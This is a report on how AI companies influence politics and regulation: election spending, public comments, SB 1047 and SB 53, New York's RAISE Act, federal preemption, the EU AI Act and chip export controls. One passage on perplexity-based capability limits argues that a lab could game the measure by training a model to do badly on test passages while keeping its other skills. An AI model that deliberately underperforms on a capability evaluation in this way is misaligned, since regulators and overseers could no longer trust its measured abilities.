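Leading the Future opposed Bores because, as a state legislator, he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. With other groups included, nearly $19 million went to support him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The safety groups outspent the industry's network by about two to one, but Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network defeated Bores but did not keep a supporter of safety rules out of the seat. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as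 an issue.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

It is hard to say how much AI had to do with these results. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate, flipping at least seven Senate seats. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans. Public First's Democratic candidates won, while its Republicans mostly lost. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked eleven candidates friendly to the industry. All eleven lost, but most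 of them were also Republicans.

In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. In a survey of more than 6,000 people earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other (Fortune, 2026).

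Wins and losses are also a poor measure of what a donor gets. The AI networks copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spreads money among candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake then advertised a success rate of about 92%. Supporting favourites changes few results, but it can earn the goodwill of people who will be in Congress anyway.

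The threat of spending may also affect how politicians vote. White argues that Fairshake's power came largely from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses have weakened it. If so, lawmakers should also fear Leading the Future less after its own losses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

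### Comments, committees and jobs

Before a US agency adopts most rules, it must publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious objections, so agencies have reason to take detailed technical comments seriously. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared more than 30 rules with almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters influenced the final text while others did not, and that businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

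In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a related problem called information capture, in which an industry can send an agency so much technical material that only people with money and specialists can keep up. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites both works. Neither work is about AI, but few groups outside the labs could check a claim about how a frontier model behaves in training.

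Labs also respond when governments ask for general advice. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI asked for a right to train models on copyrighted works. It also asked for federal protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government capacity to test models. Both companies described their requests as matters of national security.

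Such papers can differ in tone from what executives say in public. In a 2022 paper sent to European officials, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. *Time* published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had urged the US Senate to license the most powerful models. The positions are compatible, since he wanted licences only for models far more capable than GPT-3, but the paper was about rules that would have applied to OpenAI's products at the time.

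A seat on a government expert group lets a company comment on rules before they are drafted. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to advise it on AI ethics, many of them from companies, including Google. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that the group had dropped the phrase "red lines" from its guidelines under pressure from industry members. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member AI safety board that included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The next administration disbanded it in January 2025, before it had done much.

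People also move between the labs and government:

- **From industry to government.** Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Britain's equivalent recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Michael Kratsios left Scale AI to run the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI.
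- **From government to labs.** Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and later hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister.
- **Both at once.** In June 2025 the US Army made Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, officers in its reserve. Both kept their company jobs.

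Some of these moves also help governments. Christiano and Irving had spent years studying how AI could go wrong, and a testing institute needs such people to do its job. But officials who hope for a job at a lab, or still have friends or shares there, may avoid offending it. US law stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more after they leave, but it generally lets them advise an employer in private on how to approach that agency. Lobbying firms value the same contacts. Bloomberg Government reported that a former Google antitrust lawyer owns one specialist AI lobbying firm and a retired congressman owns another.

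### Research money and access for testers

Officials who distrust the labs' advice can turn to academics, but many academics depend on industry funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those with traceable funding had taken money from large technology companies. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, and OpenAI separately offered $10 million in grants.

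A grant can affect what people study even if it comes without conditions. A researcher who needs another grant, or free use of a model, has a reason to choose topics the company finds useful. Companies gain less control when someone else chooses the recipients, but the total funding depends on what the companies are willing to give, and few other donors can pay for large experiments.

Outside testers depend on the labs even more, because they cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. At a summit in England in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's institute pre-release access. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

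When a lab lets an outside evaluator test a model, it can set the length of the test, the version of the model and the terms for publishing. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. An evaluator with this kind of access can learn much more than one that waits for the public release, but it may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if it wants to test the next model.

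### How labs supply the yardsticks

Labs also designed many of the tests that laws now apply to them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, using an approach developed with METR's founders. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

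Lawmakers then made the practice compulsory. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a framework or doesn't follow its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks for a similar document.

SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the developer. The company must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it sets those thresholds itself. It can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A lab could thus stay within the law by openly weakening its framework, but could be fined for failing to follow a strict one.

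*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety techniques and evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The history of the frameworks fits this argument, but the law also means that a lab can now be penalised for breaking a promise in its framework, whereas OpenAI faced no legal consequences for failing to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Lawmakers also had little else to copy in 2025, because nobody outside the labs had run a system for managing the risks of frontier models.

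#### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

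Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, taking the *n*th root for *n* words, and dividing 1 by the result. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

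The measure has advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that any lab can calculate, and it improves steadily as labs use more computing power. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped establish that last point as lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Kaplan also replied to OpenAI, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs can easily game it. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

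The objections support each other. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep using it to build more capable models, and its score would barely change. The lab could also game the test. Labs want their models to look good on most benchmarks, but under a limit a lab would want its model to look weak, and it could train the model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other skills.

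Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how AI compares with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time, which could not do most people's jobs. Models therefore passed "human level" on this scale years ago, and somebody would have to decide what score corresponds to a dangerous ability.

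OpenAI knew its own scores when it proposed the measure, and its closest competitor also knew its own scores when it gave the first detailed public reply. Publishing figures lets outsiders compare the two companies, but a limit would be much harder to manipulate if an independent body, rather than a lab, chose the test text, kept it secret and ran the models.

### The labs' case for taking part

The labs say governments need their help. Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from unpublished training runs, and legislators who write rules without that evidence may demand something impossible or miss the real danger. Governments also struggle to hire people who could find out themselves. US law caps most civil servants' salaries at under $200,000, about half the median for a research scientist at Meta in 2025.

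Anthropic gave a second reason when it made its first gift to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. A company that believes its product is dangerous has some duty to say so to lawmakers, and if it stayed silent, lawmakers would hear mainly from its opponents.

Policymakers' need for expertise also makes regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who know they lack knowledge ask those who have it, and in AI those are large companies with an interest in the answer. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding research independently of the industry. Officials could then depend less on the labs without excluding them.

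*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic in particular of using safety rules to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, argued that a company gains from rules that hold back its rivals. The suspicion fits Anthropic's support for tighter chip export controls, which would directly hurt its Chinese rivals, better than its endorsement of SB 53. That bill reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, so it puts little burden on small start-ups.

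The controls would also hurt Nvidia, which lobbies against them, sells the chips and owns shares in Anthropic. Such conflicts give officials some protection, because each company has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. This protection is weaker on questions where the companies agree, such as faster permits for data centres, and officials then need to hear from people who don't sell chips or models.

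## Has the labs' influence changed the rules?

AI companies have persuaded lawmakers to weaken several rules since 2024, most clearly in California and New York, but they have also lost important fights. In July 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99–1 against a plan that several of the largest companies wanted, which would have stopped states from regulating AI.

One test of whether a company changed a law is to compare what it asked for with how the text changed, then look for other explanations. Someone else may have wanted the same change, or officials may have had their own reasons for it. The test misses private requests and rules that nobody proposed because they expected to lose. It can also overstate a company's influence, because a bill's sponsor may include strict terms just to trade them away.

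### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut it down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. With no federal law, the bill would in effect have set a national standard, and the technology industry lobbied intensely to defeat it, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

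The five labs did not agree about this bill or its successor, SB 53:

| Lab | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and called for federal rules instead | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed it | Google took no prominent position, but one of its trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it |
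| Meta | Opposed it, partly to protect models that anyone can download | The same trade association opposed it; Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it, calling it a "tough call" | No prominent position |

Anthropic's requests in 2024 closely match the later changes to Wiener's bill. In July it asked him to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to let the state sue over actual harm rather than inadequate precautions. On 15 August Wiener removed the division and a penalty for perjury "in response to industry advice", according to Bustamante in the European legal newsletter IRIS. Wiener also limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. But start-ups and academics had complained about the bill too, and it was then before a committee that examines what bills cost, which gave legislators another reason to drop the agency.

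Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as OpenAI had wanted, but not for the reason OpenAI had given. OpenAI had argued that rules on frontier AI belonged in Washington, partly because they affect national security. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the idea that California had no role in such matters. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

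That objection does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since its main duties apply to even fewer developers. But SB 53 requires much less of those developers, so the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested. By the time he signed it, a working group on frontier models that he set up after the veto had also given him evidence he had said he lacked.

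| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and test results | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
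| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model | No duty | No duty |
| Size test, besides compute | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same |
| Risks from models used inside the lab | Safeguards required | Public assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
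| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Public computing cluster for research | Yes | Yes | Yes, if legislators fund it |

A lab that had spent $1 billion on compute to train a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation of SB 1047, though only if the violation had caused serious harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53 it would owe at most $1 million.

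The removal of audits from SB 53 is the best evidence that opponents weakened the bill. Newsom's working group had recommended outside assessments. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, proposed yearly audits to carry out that advice, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow first. By September, legislators had removed the audits, and the committee put this first in a list of changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list also includes the higher revenue test, the lower penalty and the secrecy about models that labs use internally.

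It is harder to say which companies won these cuts, because the opponents on record were trade associations and business groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta. Anthropic supported the bill. Legislators also made one definition stricter over the summer, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

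In August 2025 OpenAI made a more specific request, asking Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for reporting incidents and only if the federal standard is at least about as strict. The law gives no credit for signing the EU code.

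Companies that wanted no law at all failed to stop SB 53. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to block it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, but Newsom signed it.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, so companies had six months to lobby her after the vote. New York governors can also negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders and the sponsor, sign the original, and have the legislature pass the changes later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls these changes "chapter amendments".

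Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators at first refused, then won back some of what she had cut, City & State New York (2025) reported. She signed the bill on 19 December, and the agreed amendments became law in March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
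|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
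| Oversight | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The shorter reporting deadline and the new office make New York's law somewhat stronger than California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that developers must also disclose who owns them.

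Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The final law exempts smaller companies from the main duties and cuts the fines by 90%, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews linked the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason when she signed the law, writing that the original bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

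Her complaint is partly fair, because "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a technology with few settled tests. But it does not explain the lower fines. By starting from SB 53, Hochul also adopted the cuts that opponents had won in California a few months earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Newsom had called his law a blueprint for other states. A company that weakens the first law of its kind may therefore weaken later ones without lobbying for each change.

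Copying has limits, though. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill that required outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI backed that bill, so at least one large lab evidently accepted the kind of audits that opponents had removed in California.

### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to preempt them all at once. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state laws. That May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a large budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in *The New York Times* as too blunt.

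The House proposal offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Trahan (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but called the ban "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry". Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. So did campaigners for children's safety and for musicians, who feared losing state protection against AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

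President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The Justice Department memorandum that created the team, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gave American dominance in AI and the burden on start-ups as reasons.

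The Justice Department first used this approach in April 2026, when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. xAI probably did not give the government the idea of challenging the law. Colorado's law was the only one Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and xAI sued four months after the order.

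#### A rising price for preemption

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer preemption in exchange for federal rules. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, and defined development as anything the developer does before deployment, a definition broad enough to cover much of SB 53.

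Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected that states would lose even mild transparency rules. When the sponsors introduced the main part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act, they had limited preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers, so states would keep their laws on children's safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge then backed the bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The sponsors had an interest in looking responsive, but they did change the text, and in this case the group that asked for the change was not a company.

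The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. A September draft by Senate negotiators went further and would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Newsom had vetoed similar ideas two years before. Supporters of overriding state laws had offered nothing in return in 2025, so the draft was a large concession.

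*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Republican and Democrat leading the talks, had not agreed on a bill by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They may want stricter rules, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that this will favour light regulation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of rules. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. State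 laws remain in force, so companies that wanted quick relief from them have so far failed to get it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, set duties according to how people would use an AI system. For example, it classed software for choosing job applicants as "high-risk", but not spam filters. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. When European governments and members of parliament discussed treating these as high-risk too, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use.

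OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper to European officials that general-purpose models should not be treated as high-risk in themselves. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat them that way, but it gave their developers separate duties, including assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material.

European companies may have had more influence than American ones at the next stage. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models. Mistral, a promising French AI start-up, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied for lighter rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments needed little persuading to protect their own AI industries, so the effect of lobbying is difficult to separate from that of national interest.

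That December, negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models' weights.

#### The code of practice

A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The experts held separate workshops with AI developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

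Google and Meta argued in early 2025 that drafts of the code went beyond the Act. The experts' third draft, in March, removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The final code still calls for independent outside evaluators. A lab can do without them only if its model is about as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Two months after the final code was published, California's legislators dropped their audit requirement under pressure from some of the same companies.

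OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

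#### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years. They wanted a pause both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models take effect on time that August. In November it proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 and delayed most duties for high-risk systems:

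| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Those built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay mainly helps companies that build or use AI for these purposes. The duties that affect frontier labs most directly had already begun. The labs benefit indirectly, because a bank or hospital may buy their models sooner if it has fewer rules to follow, but this benefit is poor evidence that the labs control European policy.

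The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in an influential 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding European technology companies back, and the Trump administration was attacking EU digital rules as unfair to American companies. Since all of this favoured a delay, nobody can say how much difference the companies' letter made.

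### Capture, stalemate or governments' own aims?

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest because an industry intended it to. California's decision to drop audits from its bill comes closest to meeting that test. The working group's advice provides a standard of the public interest that the industry did not set, and the legislature's own analysis links the departure from that advice to the bill's opponents. Even so, a legislator could reasonably have thought that a law without audits was better than another veto.

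Disagreements among the labs had a limited effect on the rules, and affected whether a law passed more than what was in it. Anthropic and OpenAI differed over whether SB 1047 should pass, but both wanted the state to have less power over developers. When companies failed to win preemption in 2025, Anthropic's opposition to it probably mattered much less than that of governors, attorneys general and child-safety campaigners.

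Governments had their own aims. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The White House wants to stay ahead of China, and European leaders want to catch up with both the United States and China. But these aims are connected to lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic both framed their 2025 requests to the White House as matters of national security. An official may have come to worry about China independently and still rely on a lab to explain which rules would slow American companies down.

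The companies did best on details that few voters follow, such as audits, fines and revenue thresholds, and worst on whether states could regulate AI at all, which was easy to understand and affected many groups outside the industry. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, similarly found that business usually got its way while the public paid little attention, but lost much of that advantage once an issue became prominent. If AI rules follow the same pattern, growing public concern about AI will make lobbying less effective, though mainly on the most prominent questions.

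### Do safety rules protect the leading labs?

Some critics think that labs support safety rules to keep out competitors. The economic argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on small companies. Suppose a law costs any developer $5 million a year. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of that on compliance, while Anthropic, at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.01%.

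The usual reply is that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempt small companies from their main duties, through the $500 million revenue test and a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A training run of that size would cost about $140 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second, a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed. A company with that much to spend on training can also pay for someone to write a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", in a statement published with *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

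The labs' behaviour also does not fit well with the charge that they use regulation to burden challengers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although a law that handicapped newcomers would have helped them as much as Anthropic. A company trying to burden its challengers would also want a low revenue threshold, but SB 53's opponents got that bill's threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million.

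Other rules do reach small companies. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models have no revenue test, and the Commission's guidelines apply them to models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute in California's threshold. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, gave relief for start-ups and open-source developers as a reason to override AB 2013. The White House's argument that state laws hurt start-ups is therefore fair for AB 2013 but much weaker for SB 53.

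SB 1047 could have hurt start-ups it did not regulate, because many build products on models that larger companies let anyone download. If Meta had stopped releasing such models for fear of being liable for how others used them, those start-ups would have had to pay a lab for access or use Chinese models. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

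Exemptions based on revenue also have a drawback, because a new lab can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has much to sell. SB 53 would exempt such a lab from the main duties until its sales grew enough. The FRONTIER Act would close some of this gap by taking account of spending on research and development, but it would also regulate well-funded newcomers that might challenge the leading labs.

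The charge would be more serious if governments began approving models before release, as the Senate draft of September 2026 might have allowed. During a three-month delay, Google would still have its older models and its advertising business, but a new lab with a single model would have nothing to sell.

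## What power do governments and local communities have over the labs?

Governments can keep chips from a lab, cut it off from foreign customers or refuse to buy from it, and towns can refuse to host its data centres. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to shut Anthropic out of military work, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company's two newest models off the market for 18 days. Both departments acted under general procurement and export laws, without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI.

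### Why compute is a good point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because officials can keep chips from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a file. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a threshold such as California's 10^26 operations. Finally, few companies make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

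Officials who can track compute know who is able to train a frontier model, and they can influence which systems companies build by deciding who gets chips. Few governments have that power. The United States has the most, because its rules cover even foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and the Netherlands decides who may buy ASML's machines. A country with no part in the supply chain can do little more than regulate the data centres and sales in its territory.

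One objection is that developers need less compute every year to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later, and a developer could build it without crossing California's threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, excluding the experiments before it, had cost only $5.6 million. The run used 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits.

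Pilz, Heim and Brown replied to this objection in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), arguing that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the biggest developers will usually reach a new ability first. If they are right, controlling compute can give a government time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but can't stop the ability from spreading eventually.

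Smuggling also weakens the export rules. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If most were about as powerful as an H100, that was roughly two-thirds of xAI's fleet at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export rules, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But as of July 2026, it had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures in S&P Global (2026).

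### Who wants chip export controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Among the labs, Anthropic has pushed hardest for tighter controls. Dario Amodei argues that chips are the main thing Chinese developers lack, and in January 2026 he compared selling them Nvidia's better chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, said in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls don't work, because China could build its own factories or find another way round them.

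Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the export controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei and so help China build its own chip industry. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China. That would have given the two cloud companies priority for scarce chips. Nvidia lobbied against the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act.

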